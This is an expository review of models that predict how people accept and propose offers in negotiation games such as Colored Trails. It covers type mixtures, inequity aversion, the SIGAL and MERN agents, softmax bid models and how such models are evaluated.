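| Probability that this type refuses | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two | 0.231 | 0.065 |
| Probability of the type after the refusal | 0.78 | 0.22 |

One refusal raises the probability that the responder is outcome-focused from 36 to 78 per cent and lowers the chance that they would accept the same offer again from 70 to 48 per cent. After a second refusal, these probabilities would be 96 and 38 per cent. If the responder had accepted the first time, the probability that they are outcome-focused would have fallen from 36 to 19 per cent. The size of the change depends on how much the two types differ in their likelihood of accepting the offer. If both are equally likely to accept it, the response gives no information about the responder's type.

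This calculation assumes that a person keeps the same type from one game to the next. Gal and colleagues instead treated all 192 games as independent when fitting their model, so the same person could count as outcome-focused in one game and trade-focused in the next. They left it to future work to tie each participant to one type. Their types strictly describe responses, so using them to describe people requires the extra assumption that each person's type stays the same.

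Economists who estimate such mixtures usually do make the tie. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, wrote the probability of a person's whole record as

Σ_t P(t) × Π_d P(y_d | x_d, t)

where the product runs over everything that person chose. They also gave each type a separate parameter for consistency, so that noisy choices do not get mixed up with weak preferences. And they had far more data on each person. Swiss students made 117 choices between two divisions of money, then made the same 117 choices again three months later. The researchers dropped 14 students who switched back and forth too erratically, which left 160. With so many choices per person, Bayes' rule assigned almost every student to a single type with a probability close to one.

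No standard statistical test gives the right number of types. Bruhin and colleagues chose three, the number that assigned people to types least ambiguously relative to the improvement in fit. With two or four types, the estimates changed noticeably between the sessions. Roughly 40 per cent of the students were strongly altruistic and would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead, and 19 cents when behind. About half were moderately altruistic and would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth disliked being behind. Bruhin and colleagues state that these students would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who had more, but that figure seems to be a mistake. The group's weight of 0.437, quoted in the previous section, implies 0.437 / 1.437, or about 30 cents. Dropping a minus sign from the formula gives 78 cents.

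The small group matters most for predicting refusals, because a responder who refuses an unequal offer gives up their own share to reduce the proposer's payoff. A single set of weights for everybody misses this group. It implies that students would reduce someone else's payoff only by mistake, but up to a fifth of them did so at a cost to themselves.

The types also predicted what the students did in other games, including ten trust games and two games with rewards and punishments. The three types predicted almost as well as separate estimates for each student, with 12 preference parameters instead of 640. This is more encouraging than the test by Blanco and colleagues, in which weights from two games explained little of what the same people did in two others. Bruhin and colleagues had many more choices from each person, which may account for some of the difference. Their model still failed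 in places, such as predicting that students who disliked being behind would never repay another player's trust, when in fact they did if repaying was moderately cheap.

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, also found three types, though not the same three, in a broader sample of 1,731 Swiss adults. They grouped people by the similarity of their raw choices, without assuming a utility function. Across four data sets, 45 to 53 per cent were averse to inequality, 30 to 42 per cent were altruistic, and 10 to 24 per cent were mostly selfish. Bruhin and colleagues, whose participants were all students, had found neither an inequality-averse type nor a selfish one. They cite earlier evidence that young, highly educated people are less averse to inequality. A negotiator that based its types on student experiments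 would therefore underestimate how many people in the general population pay to reduce inequality.

Fehr and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each group and predicted choices in new situations. These three functions predicted 66.5 to 72.5 per cent of choices exactly, depending on the data set, and functions fitted to each person separately predicted 67.9 to 70.4 per cent. Gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that uses no theory of how people trade off payoffs, reproduced at least 96.8 per cent of the choices they were trained on but only 27.9 to 33.0 per cent of the new ones. A utility function is useful here because it specifies how a choice should change when the payoffs change.

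### How people infer each other's preferences

People face the same problem as the program when they infer what someone else cares about. Stanley and colleagues studied how people solve it, using a dictator game in which the chooser picks one of two divisions. In their utility Bayesian model, an observer starts with a spread of beliefs about the chooser's weights. After each choice, the observer raises the probability of weights that made the choice likely and lowers the rest. The table above shows the same kind of update, but with two types instead of many finely spaced combinations of weights.

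In the first experiment, 83 students watched four computer characters choose and then predicted what each would do with other payoffs. One character valued both players' payoffs equally, one was selfish, one wanted the other player to get less, and one preferred to get less itself. Stanley and colleagues compared several accounts of the students' predictions by their total error, for which lower is better:

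| Model of the observer | Total error |
|---|---|
| Belief spread over finely spaced weights | 5,811 |
| Best model with a few types | about 8,470 |
| Initial belief that never changes | 10,684 |
| Attention to the last choice only | 12,058 |
| Guessing | 13,272 |

The search for the best model with a few types covered more than 15,000 combinations. The result is surprising because the characters did come in four types. A model that began with those four types in their true proportions fit the students' predictions worse than guessing did, because the students could not have known the proportions in advance. The finding is about how observers think and does not show that preferences in the population vary smoothly. The comparison also used only two weights, one for each player's payoff.

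Learning about one person takes a fair number of observations. In simulations, the correlation between the observer's estimate of a chooser's altruism and the true value reached 0.89 after 24 choices. Over the last three choices, it was 0.93 to 0.95 when choosers were consistent and 0.80 to 0.84 when they were erratic. The average participant in the Colored Trails study gave only about six responses.

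In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices. This let Stanley and colleagues estimate what people wanted separately from what they expected others to want. The averages were:

| Weight | Choosers' own preferences | Predictors' initial expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other player's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
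| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they reversed the roles of the two kinds of inequality. They did not appear to project their own preferences onto others, since the correlations between each person's preferences and what they expected of others were small and not statistically significant.

The individual estimates need some caution. Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. That figure averages the ratios of the 30 students who gave both payoffs positive weight, and a few people with almost no concern for others can inflate it. On average, the same students put 0.755 of the weight on their own payoff, a ratio of about three to one. A third of all choosers gave the other player's payoff a negative weight, but the students received course credit rather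 than money, so they may have given up little by being spiteful. When the researchers fitted their seven-parameter function to simulated choosers with known weights, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism but 0.60 for the dislike of being ahead.

The predictors' mistaken view of inequality might be correct in a negotiation. In the estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected from games where both players make decisions, people dislike being behind far more than being ahead. The students may have applied expectations from everyday bargaining, where the other side can respond, to a task where the other player could do nothing.

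## Choosing an offer from predicted acceptance

The offers that responders are most likely to accept usually leave the proposer with the least, so a proposer with an acceptance model still needs a rule for weighing the chance of a deal against its value to the proposer.

### The expected-score rule

Gal and colleagues had their agent propose whichever offer gave it the highest expected score. For each possible offer o, the agent multiplies its score under the deal by the probability of acceptance, adds its fallback score multiplied by the probability of refusal, and averages over the types of responder:

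E(o) = Σ_t P(t) × [P(accept | o, t) × S_P(o) + (1 − P(accept | o, t)) × F_P]

The agent's score under a deal does not depend on who accepts it. The types therefore matter only through the average probability of acceptance, and the formula reduces to

E(o) = F_P + P(accept | o) × (S_P(o) − F_P)

Since F_P is the same for every offer, the agent chooses the offer with the largest product of its own gain and the probability of acceptance. The Nash bargaining offer instead maximises the product of the agent's gain and the responder's gain. The agent chooses selfishly, and takes the responder's sense of fairness into account only because unfair offers are more likely to be rejected.

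In the first section's example, with fallback scores of 75 and 150, the learned agent gained 95 points from the equal offer, while the equilibrium agent made an offer that would have gained it 105 but was refused. The equilibrium agent's offer would have had the higher expected gain only if its chance of acceptance was more than about 0.905 times that of the equal offer. If the equal offer had a 90 per cent chance, the other would need more than about 81 per cent. The equal offer's expected gain would then be 90 per cent of 95, or 85.5 points, which is more than the 75 the proposer would gain from the Nash bargaining offer even if that offer were certain to be accepted.

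How a responder should have felt about the greedier offer depends on a number that exists in two versions. The responder's score under it is 155 in the 2004 paper and 160 in the 2010 article by Gal and colleagues. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, refusing is worth 150 − 75β to this responder, who keeps a lead of 75 points. Accepting is worth 155 − 25α or 160 − 20α. The responder therefore refuses if

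α > 0.2 + 3β (with 155 points), or α > 0.5 + 3.75β (with 160 points)

Someone with a β of 0 refuses 155 points if α exceeds 0.2, and 160 points if α exceeds 0.5. In games where both players make decisions, Nunnari and Pozzi found average weights of 0.63 for α and 0.11 for β. With that β, the α threshold rises to 0.53 for 155 points and 0.91 for 160, so a responder with those average weights would refuse 155 and accept 160. With their overall averages, 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β, the responder would accept either. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction here, because the result depends on which averages are used and, with the first pair, on the five-point discrepancy.

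The rule also works well only if the acceptance model is accurate for individual offers, not just on average. If the model's estimate for each offer is a little too high or too low at random, an agent that picks the offer with the largest product from thirty or forty distinct offers will tend to pick one whose chance of acceptance the model overestimates. The risk is greatest for offers that people rarely make, because the training data contain few responses to them.

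### The test against people and two benchmarks

To evaluate the agent, Gal and colleagues recruited ten new people, split them into two groups of five, and added three computer proposers to each group. In every round, one person and the three programs made offers on identical boards, each to a different human responder. The researchers did not tell participants that some proposers were programs. One program used the learned model with two types of responder, another made the equilibrium offer, and the third made the Nash bargaining offer. One group played 7 rounds and the other 14.

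| Proposer | Total score | Average per round | Accepted | Declined | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 2,880 | 137 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium offer | 2,100 | 100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining offer | 2,400 | 114 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| People | 2,440 | 116 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

The learned agent outscored human proposers mostly because its deals were worth more. Responders refused 5 of its 21 offers but only 1 of the 17 that human proposers made, so both kinds of proposer completed 16 deals. Each of the learned agent's deals was worth about 27 points more, if the fallback scores were similar in the rounds without a deal. The learned agent also made an offer in every round, while the Nash bargaining agent made none in the five rounds where no deal would have left both players better off. The equilibrium agent made offers in those rounds too, so some of the eight refusals it received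 probably came from responders who had nothing to gain.

The learned agent's average score was significantly higher than the equilibrium agent's at the 5 per cent level. Its lead over human proposers was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which falls short of the usual standard. In the 2010 article, its lead over the Nash bargaining agent was also significant at the 5 per cent level.

These significance levels probably overstate the certainty. Ten people gave all 75 responses, and one person's answers tend to be similar, which an ordinary t-test doesn't account for. The ranking would also have changed if a few answers had been different. In the round above, the learned agent would have lost 95 points if its offer had been refused. At that rate, five more refusals would have eliminated its lead over human proposers.

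Some of the reported scores are also impossible under the published rules. With four chips each, nobody could finish with more than 135 points, counting 100 for reaching the goal and 5 for each of seven leftover chips. Yet the learned agent averaged 137, and the example round contains scores of up to 190. The researchers must have used more chips or different point values than they describe. This doesn't undermine the comparison between proposers, who all faced the same boards, but nobody can rebuild the example rounds from the papers.

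It is fairly believable that the learned agent beats the equilibrium offer, because the margin was large (37 points a round) and people were already known to refuse such offers in ultimatum games. It is much less clear from the test why the agent did well, because Gal and colleagues did not try the model with one type of responder, or a simple rule such as proposing the deal that makes the final scores most nearly equal. In the example round, that rule would have chosen the same offer as the learned agent. The human proposer chose it too, and the agent matched the human offer in three other rounds. The Nash bargaining agent matched it in two and the equilibrium agent in none.

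### Asking a better-off responder for a favour

In another round, the proposer's fallback score was 45 and the responder's was 170. The learned agent proposed a deal that would raise its own score to 70 and cut the responder's to 150. The responder accepted, giving up 20 points so that a stranger could gain 25. The agent made four offers of this kind, and responders accepted them all, although the training data contained only one such agreement.

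The expected-score rule makes these requests easy to justify. A refusal leaves the proposer with its fallback score, so any chance of acceptance above zero makes asking better than saying nothing. The two benchmark agents never ask, because by definition neither proposes a deal that makes the responder worse off. (A negotiator that expected to meet the same person again might have to count the resentment that a cheeky request can cause, but these games lasted one round.)

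The responders' reasons for agreeing are less clear. Gal and colleagues call the responder in the published example altruistic, but inequity aversion would also explain the answer, since the deal reduces the responder's lead from 125 points to 80. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, accepting is worth 150 − 80β and refusing 170 − 125β, so the responder accepts if β is above 0.44, which is higher than the average estimate of 0.331. The favour costs the responder 80 cents for every dollar the proposer gains. Among Bruhin and colleagues' students, only the strongly altruistic, about 40 per cent of the sample, would pay that much. If 40 per cent of responders were willing, all four would agree less than 3 per cent of the time. The papers give scores for only one of the four favours, however, so the other three may have cost less. The stakes were also very small, since 20 points were worth 20 cents.

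The learned model's forecast was right, which was all the agent needed, but the model reached it in an odd way. Outcome-focused responders put a large positive weight on their lead in the final scores, but the model gives refusal a utility of zero on every board. The 80-point lead under the deal therefore counts as a reason to accept, even though refusing would have preserved a lead of 125. Taken literally, this means that these responders give points away because they enjoy being ahead. More likely, the feature reflects a willingness to help when one is already well off.

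### SIGAL and revelation games

In the games so far, both players knew each other's goal. *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011) applied the same approach to games where goals are private. Each player has two equally likely goal squares, and only that player knows which is the real one. Both players first decide simultaneously whether to disclose their goal, and they cannot lie about it. A randomly chosen player then makes an offer, which the other player either accepts or answers with a counter-offer. If the first player refuses the counter-offer, the game ends with no deal. Disclosing a goal makes a useful trade easier to find, but a player who keeps it secret can ask for more chips than they need.

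The researchers' agent, SIGAL (Sigmoid Acceptance Learning Agent), has to forecast four human decisions:

| Decision | How SIGAL predicts it |
|---|---|
| Whether the person discloses their goal | How often people in the same position did so (37 to 46 per cent) |
| The person's first offer | How often past proposers asked for each level of gain |
| The person's response to an offer | A sigmoid model using the responder's gain, the proposer's advantage, the previous offer and who disclosed |
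| The person's counter-offer | A fixed assumption that people return the gain they were offered |

SIGAL reasons backwards from the last round, where it uses the expected-score rule. In the first round a refusal leads to a counter-offer rather than straight to the fallback score. If g is SIGAL's gain from an offer and V is what it expects to gain after a refusal, the offer is worth

P(accept | o) × g + (1 − P(accept | o)) × V

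When SIGAL is the first responder, it accepts only if the offer is worth more than the expected value of its own best counter-offer. SIGAL also replaces each gain g with g^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), which makes it cautious by shrinking large gains relative to small ones. If ρ were 0.5, SIGAL would prefer an offer with twice the gain of another only if its chance of acceptance were more than about 71 per cent of the other's, instead of 50 per cent.

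The assumption about counter-offers is the weakest part of the model. If SIGAL proposes 115 points for itself and 125 for the person, the model predicts that a person who refuses will counter with an offer worth 125 to SIGAL, so SIGAL would be better off if the person refused. But the later journal version, *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2014), reports that human proposers offered each other an average gain of 96 points in the first round and 81 in the second. It acknowledges that people may not behave as SIGAL assumes.

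The training data were better suited to the task than the 2004 data. The researchers used 44 games between people and 170 games in which people faced a program that made random offers. The random offers showed how people respond to offers that nobody would normally make. The researchers then fitted ten versions of the acceptance model and chose among them by SIGAL's expected earnings under each. That criterion favours versions that overestimate how readily people accept.

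SIGAL nevertheless did well. The 2011 paper compares 110 of its games with 22 games between people that the researchers had kept out of training, while the 2014 article covers 238 SIGAL games and the whole set of 66 between people:

| Measure | SIGAL | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain as first proposer (2011) | 111 | 87 |
| Average gain as second proposer (2011) | 121 | 77 |
| Games without a deal (2011) | 2% | 27% |
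| First-round offers accepted (2014) | 62% | 49% |
| Second-round offers accepted (2014) | 83% | 63% |

In the 2011 paper, people's second-round offers were accepted only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for SIGAL's, a difference Peled and colleagues call striking. But the 14 per cent figure rests on very few games. A 27 per cent failure rate in 22 games means six ended without a deal, so an acceptance rate of 14 per cent corresponds to one offer in seven. The 63 per cent from the larger set is a safer figure.

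SIGAL asked for about as much as human proposers did (121 points against 123 in the first round of the 2011 games) but offered the responder more (120 against 96). Its offers always let the responder reach the goal. People evidently missed trades that would have helped the other player without lowering their own score. A program could find many of those trades by searching the possible exchanges, without a model of social preferences, so we can't tell from this comparison how much SIGAL's predictions helped. People also gained more on average when they played SIGAL (112 points) than when they played one another (91).

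### Why the equilibrium agent lost

A selfish responder would accept any gain in the last round, so whoever proposes second can claim nearly everything. The first proposer therefore has to offer the other player at least as much as that player could claim by proposing second. On one board, the equilibrium first offer gives away 21 of the proposer's 24 chips for two in return, and the players end with 105 and 295 points.

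The equilibrium agent followed this logic against people in 118 games. In the first round it offered them an average gain of 219 points and kept 20, and they accepted 82 per cent of the time. In the last round it asked for 215 and offered 25, and they refused 54 per cent of the time. Kraus (2016) reports in *Human-Agent Decision-making* that people playing one another did better than the equilibrium agent, and mentions the agent's rejected last-round offers and its small profit from the first-round ones.

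The equilibrium agent seems to have lost more points by being generous in the first round than by asking for almost everything in the last. Multiplying the average gain by the acceptance rate gives roughly 99 points for a last-round offer (215 × 0.46) but only 16 for a first-round one (20 × 0.82). SIGAL's last-round offers in 2011 were worth about 110 (126 × 0.87), so asking for almost everything was only slightly worse than asking for half, even though most people refused. This estimate is consistent with the summary of Peled's (2011) thesis, also titled *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, which reports that equilibrium agents did as well as people when they made the last offer, but worse overall. Their mistake in the first round was to assume that a human making the second offer would demand as much as they would.

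### What disclosure costs

SIGAL's model predicted that disclosing its goal would make no significant difference to its earnings. The researchers tested this by running one version that always disclosed its goal and one that never did. The first gained 114 points on average and the second 118, a difference that was not statistically significant.

On the board where one player lacked two chips and the other lacked one, the version of SIGAL that kept its own goal secret asked for 125 points when the person had disclosed their goal and 115 when they had not. The acceptance model may explain the difference, because it predicts that people who have disclosed are more likely to accept a given offer. If disclosure is coded as 0 or 1, the person's disclosure, with a weight of 0.258, raises a 50 per cent chance of acceptance to 56 per cent. The proposer's disclosure, with a weight of 0.035, raises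 it by less than one percentage point.

Disclosing a goal is much less dangerous than disclosing a limit, because a goal in Colored Trails reveals only which chips a player needs. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, includes a careful rule-based agent that captures an average of 0.70 on a normalised measure of surplus. When the agent added one sentence stating the worst deal it would accept, and its strategy was otherwise unchanged, every agreement was exactly at that limit and the surplus fell to zero. People might not exploit the information so completely, but they would learn from it precisely how far they could push.

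SIGAL could disclose everything or nothing. *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2013) introduced a successor, MERN, for a game of up to five rounds in which players hide their chips and can reveal a few at a time. MERN's model predicted whether people would accept an offer with 71 per cent accuracy, which is only modestly useful because people refused 64 per cent of one another's offers. MERN still averaged 102 points in 24 games, against 64 for people playing one another. It made demanding offers in the first four rounds and a generous one in the fifth if there was still no deal. People accepted only 19 per cent of its offers, compared with 36 per cent of those from other people, so a high acceptance rate is a poor measure of a negotiator that can make further offers after a refusal.

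MERN's results depended on the rules of the games it had learned from. When the researchers cut the game to two rounds without changing the model, its average score fell to 64, still above the 33 that people scored when playing each other. Dividing the old five-round games into two-round segments and recalculating the features raised MERN's score to 84 with no new data. Kraus describes the same limit for SIGAL, which the researchers could adapt to similar games without new data, whereas a completely new setting would require collecting data and adjusting the learning method again.

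## Predicting which offer a person will make

SIGAL used a fitted model to predict how people respond to offers, but it forecast the offers they make using only past frequencies and a fixed assumption. Bids are harder to predict than responses because the appeal of each offer depends on the others available. A proposer is likely to offer a deal that gains them 60 points if no other deal gains them more than 40, but unlikely to offer it if several others would gain them 100.

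Gal and Pfeffer built a bid model for one-shot Colored Trails in 2006. It uses the same four features as the acceptance model, but from the proposer's side. They again assumed that there are a few types of people, who weight the features differently.

### The softmax rule over a set of offers

A proposer of type t gives each candidate offer j a score u_t(x_j), the weighted sum of its features. The probability of choosing that offer is

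P(j | t) = e^(u_t(x_j)) / Σ_k e^(u_t(x_k))

where the sum runs over every candidate on the board. As in the acceptance model, the forecast averages this over the types.

Take three offers from the game tabulated in the first section, and a proposer who cares only about their own gain, with a weight of 0.2 for every ten points:

| Offer | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain | Score | e^score | Probability |
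|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 105 | 5 | 2.1 | 8.17 | 42% |
| Equal final scores | 95 | 20 | 1.9 | 6.69 | 35% |
| Nash bargaining | 75 | 40 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 23% |

The probabilities must add up to one, so adding a good new offer would lower all three. With only two candidates, the rule reduces to the sigmoid from the acceptance model, applied to the difference between their scores. This proposer would choose the equal offer over the equilibrium offer with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or 45 per cent.

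Economists call the same formula a conditional logit. In *Discrete Choice Models*, Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) derive it by assuming that people always choose the option they like best, but that the researcher observes only part of what makes an option attractive. The unobserved part varies independently across options and follows a particular skewed distribution. The randomness in the model can therefore come from whatever the features leave out, as well as from human error.

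Under this rule, anything that is the same for every offer on a board cancels out, including both fallback scores. The advantage of outcome and the advantage of trade therefore always change by the same amount from one offer to another. Moving from the equilibrium offer to the equal one, for example, lowers both by 25 points. Only the number of points each player would get still matters, so the four weights are equivalent to two. Each type amounts to a rate at which the proposer trades their own points for the responder's. Among the three offers above, a proposer prefers the equal one if a point for the responder is worth between two thirds of a point and a whole point of their own. That rate could reflect generosity or fear of a refusal, which is why *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) modelled the two separately.

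### Learning from single offers and from pairs

Gal and Pfeffer compared two ways to learn the weights. The first predicts separately, for each candidate offer, whether the person chose it. It applies the sigmoid to the offer's own score and adjusts the weights as in the acceptance model, upwards for the chosen offer's features and downwards for those of every offer the person did not choose.

This method ignores the competition between offers. Its probabilities for one board need not add up to one, and it can attribute one person's choice of an offer and rejection of another to different types. It can also distort what the feature weights imply about preferences, because any given offer is rarely chosen. With about 30 candidates, a typical offer has a one-in-thirty chance, which corresponds to a score of about −3.4. The published formula has no constant term, so the feature weights have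 to produce that score.

The second method compares the chosen offer with each of the others in turn. For a passed-over offer j, let d_i be the chosen offer's value on feature i minus offer j's value. The model's probability that the person would prefer the chosen offer to offer j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ_i w_i × d_i))

and the update is

w_i ← w_i + η × (1 − p) × d_i

When there are several types, each type's step size η is also multiplied by the probability that this type made the bid. That probability comes from the softmax over the whole board, so the model assumes that a single type made the entire choice.

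Suppose the proposer in the example chose the equal offer, and compare it with the equilibrium offer. To keep the arithmetic short, use one type, two features measured in tens of points, and a step size of 0.05:

| | Individual benefit | Advantage of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offer (chosen) | 9.5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium offer (passed over) | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference d | −1 | −2.5 |
| Weight before | 0.200 | 0 |
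| Change: 0.05 × 0.55 × d | −0.027 | −0.069 |
| Weight after | 0.173 | −0.069 |

The model had given this preference a probability of 45 per cent, so 1 − p is 0.55, and the update raises the probability to 50 per cent. The proposer gave up ten points and a lead of 25, so the model now puts less weight on gain and a negative weight on being ahead. The comparison with the Nash bargaining offer then raises both weights again, because the chosen offer is higher on both features. One bid on a board with 30 candidate offers provides 29 such comparisons, and the weights settle where the updates from all the games balance.

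Economists usually fit the conditional logit to the whole set of options at once. This is easy for a single type because the log-likelihood has only one peak. If the softmax rule is correct, the pairwise method should approach the same weights given enough data. It can ignore the other 28 offers because, under softmax, they don't affect the odds between the two offers being compared.

### How well the models predicted human bids

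The human data came from 169 games. Gal and Pfeffer trained each model on nine tenths of the games, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until each tenth had served as the test set. They measured accuracy, which is how often people made the offer with the highest predicted probability, and likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the offers people made.

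| Model | Types | Likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every offer | – | 0.0318 | 3.75% |
| Separate offers | 1 | 0.0345 | 5.6% |
| Separate offers | 2 | 0.0344 | 6.3% |
| Separate offers | 3 | 0.0341 | 6.9% |
| Pairs | 1 | 0.0483 | 8.1% |
| Pairs | 2 | 0.0591 | 8.1% |
| Pairs | 3 | 0.0609 | 8.1% |

The accuracy figures are too imprecise to rank the two learned models, which differ by only two correct predictions out of 160. The figures correspond to 6 correct predictions for guessing, 11 for the best separate model and 13 for the pairwise model.

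Likelihood gives much stronger evidence, because every game contributes to it, including those where the top prediction was wrong. Guessing has a likelihood of 0.0318, equivalent to choosing blindly among 31 offers, while the pairwise model has a likelihood of 0.0609, equivalent to choosing among 16. That is an improvement of 1.9 times per game, which over 160 games makes the whole record about 10^45 times as probable under the model as under guessing. Some games presumably came from the same people, but even if only 16 were independent, the factor would still be about 30,000.

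The comparison with the separate method needs more caution because Gal and Pfeffer do not say whether they rescaled that method's probabilities to add up to one before scoring them. If they did not, that explains part of the method's low likelihood.

Adding a second type improved the pairwise likelihood considerably, but adding a third improved it only slightly. Two types were also enough in the acceptance model, although nobody has shown that the proposer types correspond to the responder types.

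### What the synthetic games say about noise

Gal and Pfeffer also generated 1,000 artificial games in which a softmax model with three known types made the bids. They could then compare the learned models with the model that had produced the data. The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement over guessing each model achieved, measured by log-likelihood:

| Model | Likelihood | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
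|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every offer | 0.0320 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Separate offers | 0.0346 | 22.1% | 12% |
| Pairs | 0.0603 | 22.1% | 96% |
| True model | 0.0620 | 22.1% | 100% |

Even the true model predicted the right bid only 22 per cent of the time. Softmax choices are random by design, so knowing the exact weights is not enough to predict the next offer with certainty. In the three-offer example, the best guess, the equilibrium offer, would be wrong 58 per cent of the time.

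The 22 per cent, however, depends on the weights that the researchers gave their artificial proposers. Larger weights would have made the bids easier to guess, so the figure is not a ceiling for predicting people. The 8 per cent accuracy on human games could mean that people are more erratic than the artificial proposers, or that the four features miss something people care about. One way to find out would be to have many people bid on the same board. The share who chose the most popular offer would be the highest accuracy possible on that board for a model that has no information about the individual.

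The last column is based on completeness, a measure Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022. It scores a model on a scale where a simple baseline is 0 per cent and the best achievable prediction is 100 per cent. Nobody knows the best achievable prediction for the human games, so the column can't be calculated for them.

### Scoring a probability instead of a guess

The three models of the synthetic games predicted the correct offer equally often, but they assigned different probabilities to the other offers. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, a 2013 comparison of behavioural models, uses likelihood because accuracy does not measure the probabilities a model assigns to the other actions.

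Counting correct guesses can also favour a worse model. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) give the example of ten players, six who defect and four who cooperate. A model that predicts 60 per cent defection matches the data perfectly but has an expected error rate of 48 per cent, while a model that predicts that everyone will defect has an error rate of only 40 per cent.

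Likelihood falls to zero if a model assigns zero probability to a single offer that someone makes, so the equilibrium prediction would score zero almost immediately. Likelihood is also a poor way to compare data sets, since a model can score better on one just because the people in it behave more alike. The pairwise model's nearly identical likelihoods on human and synthetic games (0.0609 and 0.0603) therefore do not show that it described both equally well. d'Eon and colleagues instead recommend the squared difference between predicted and observed frequencies, which is zero for a perfect prediction. That requires many people to face the same choice, but Colored Trails experiments usually generate a new board for each game.

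A negotiator also needs the whole distribution to make decisions. Suppose a program can take a certain gain of 15 points from someone else or wait for the proposer in the first table, whose offers would gain it 5, 20 or 40 points. To maximize its average gain, the program should wait, because the average over all three offers is 0.42 × 5 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.23 × 40, or about 18. If it considered only the most likely offer, which gains it 5, it would take the 15 instead.

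A program can also train against offers sampled from the distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Green and Plunkett, 2023) describes a neural network trained on eBay negotiations that predicts when buyers arrive and what they offer. The paper's bargaining agent learned by playing against offers sampled from this network. Some of the network's randomness reflects missing data, because its inputs recorded whether a message accompanied an offer but not whether the message was friendly or rude. The network also had no examples of offers that people never make, such as zero dollars, so Green and Plunkett restricted the agent to common offers. They don't report how accurately the network predicts a buyer's first offer.

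### Stronger learners

More data and more flexible methods should predict offers better than a weighted sum of four features, but the later evidence on one-shot offers is indirect. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) trained gradient-boosted trees to predict what a person would do in one role in an economic game from that person's choices in other roles. The data came from 78,657 people, mostly in classrooms, and covered ten roles, including the proposer in the ultimatum game. On average over the ten roles, predicting that a person would act like a randomly chosen other player gave 1.43 times the trees' error, and a uniform random guess gave 1.73 times.

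This means the trees' error was 30 per cent lower than that of a random human choice. Much of that reduction may come from guessing near the middle. If choices follow a bell curve, always guessing the median gives an error about 29 per cent lower than a random draw from the same curve. Choices in these games are often bunched at a few values, so the comparison is rough, but a constant guess would have been a better benchmark for how much the trees learned about individuals. The average also does not show how well the trees predicted proposers.

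These errors measure the distance between the predicted and actual offers, which makes sense when offers lie on a single scale from nothing to everything. A prediction of 45 per cent is nearly right if the person offers 50. In Colored Trails, two offers can give the responder the same gain and the proposer very different ones, so a single number does not identify the bid. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) also predicted the next offer as a number. Their best features reduced the error by 14 per cent, but the bargainers were AI agents and the games lasted several rounds. Neither this result nor the earlier errors can be compared directly with Gal and Pfeffer's 8 per cent.

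### Near-duplicate offers

Under the softmax rule, the odds between two offers don't depend on the other offers, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains why the converse holds if there are at least three options, the odds between any two depend only on the difference in their utilities, and better options are always likelier. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. Only an exponential function turns added differences into multiplied odds, so the rule must be softmax. With two options, this condition doesn't restrict the rule, and many other S-shaped curves would also work. Bids can therefore test the property, but acceptance decisions can't because they involve only two options.

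The property fails when some offers are nearly the same. If the board in the example allowed three versions of the equilibrium offer with identical payoffs, softmax would count each one separately and raise their combined probability from 42 to 69 per cent. The proposer's preferences have not changed, so someone who favoured an equal outcome seems to have no reason to abandon it. Many exchanges on a Colored Trails board have identical payoffs, so the forecast depends on which of them the researcher lists as candidates. Merging them removes the exact duplicates, but offers that differ by a few points remain.

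*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people choosing routes around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same map with two more, similar routes on the right. Softmax predicted that only 23 per cent of them would go left, but 41 per cent did. The difference from the softmax prediction was statistically significant. However, the second group had only 37 people, and choosing a route is simpler than choosing an offer.

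Discrete-choice economics has three standard remedies. The nested logit puts similar options into groups. The probability of a group g is proportional to

(Σ_(j in g) e^(u_j / ρ))^ρ

and within the group each option's probability is proportional to e^(u_j / ρ). When ρ is 1, this is ordinary softmax. As ρ approaches zero, the group counts as a single option. For the three copies of the equilibrium offer, the combined probability is 69 per cent with ρ at 1, 56 per cent with ρ at 0.5, and 42 per cent with ρ close to zero. The data determine ρ, but the researcher has to choose the groups, and Imbens and Wooldridge warn that the results may be sensitive to that choice.

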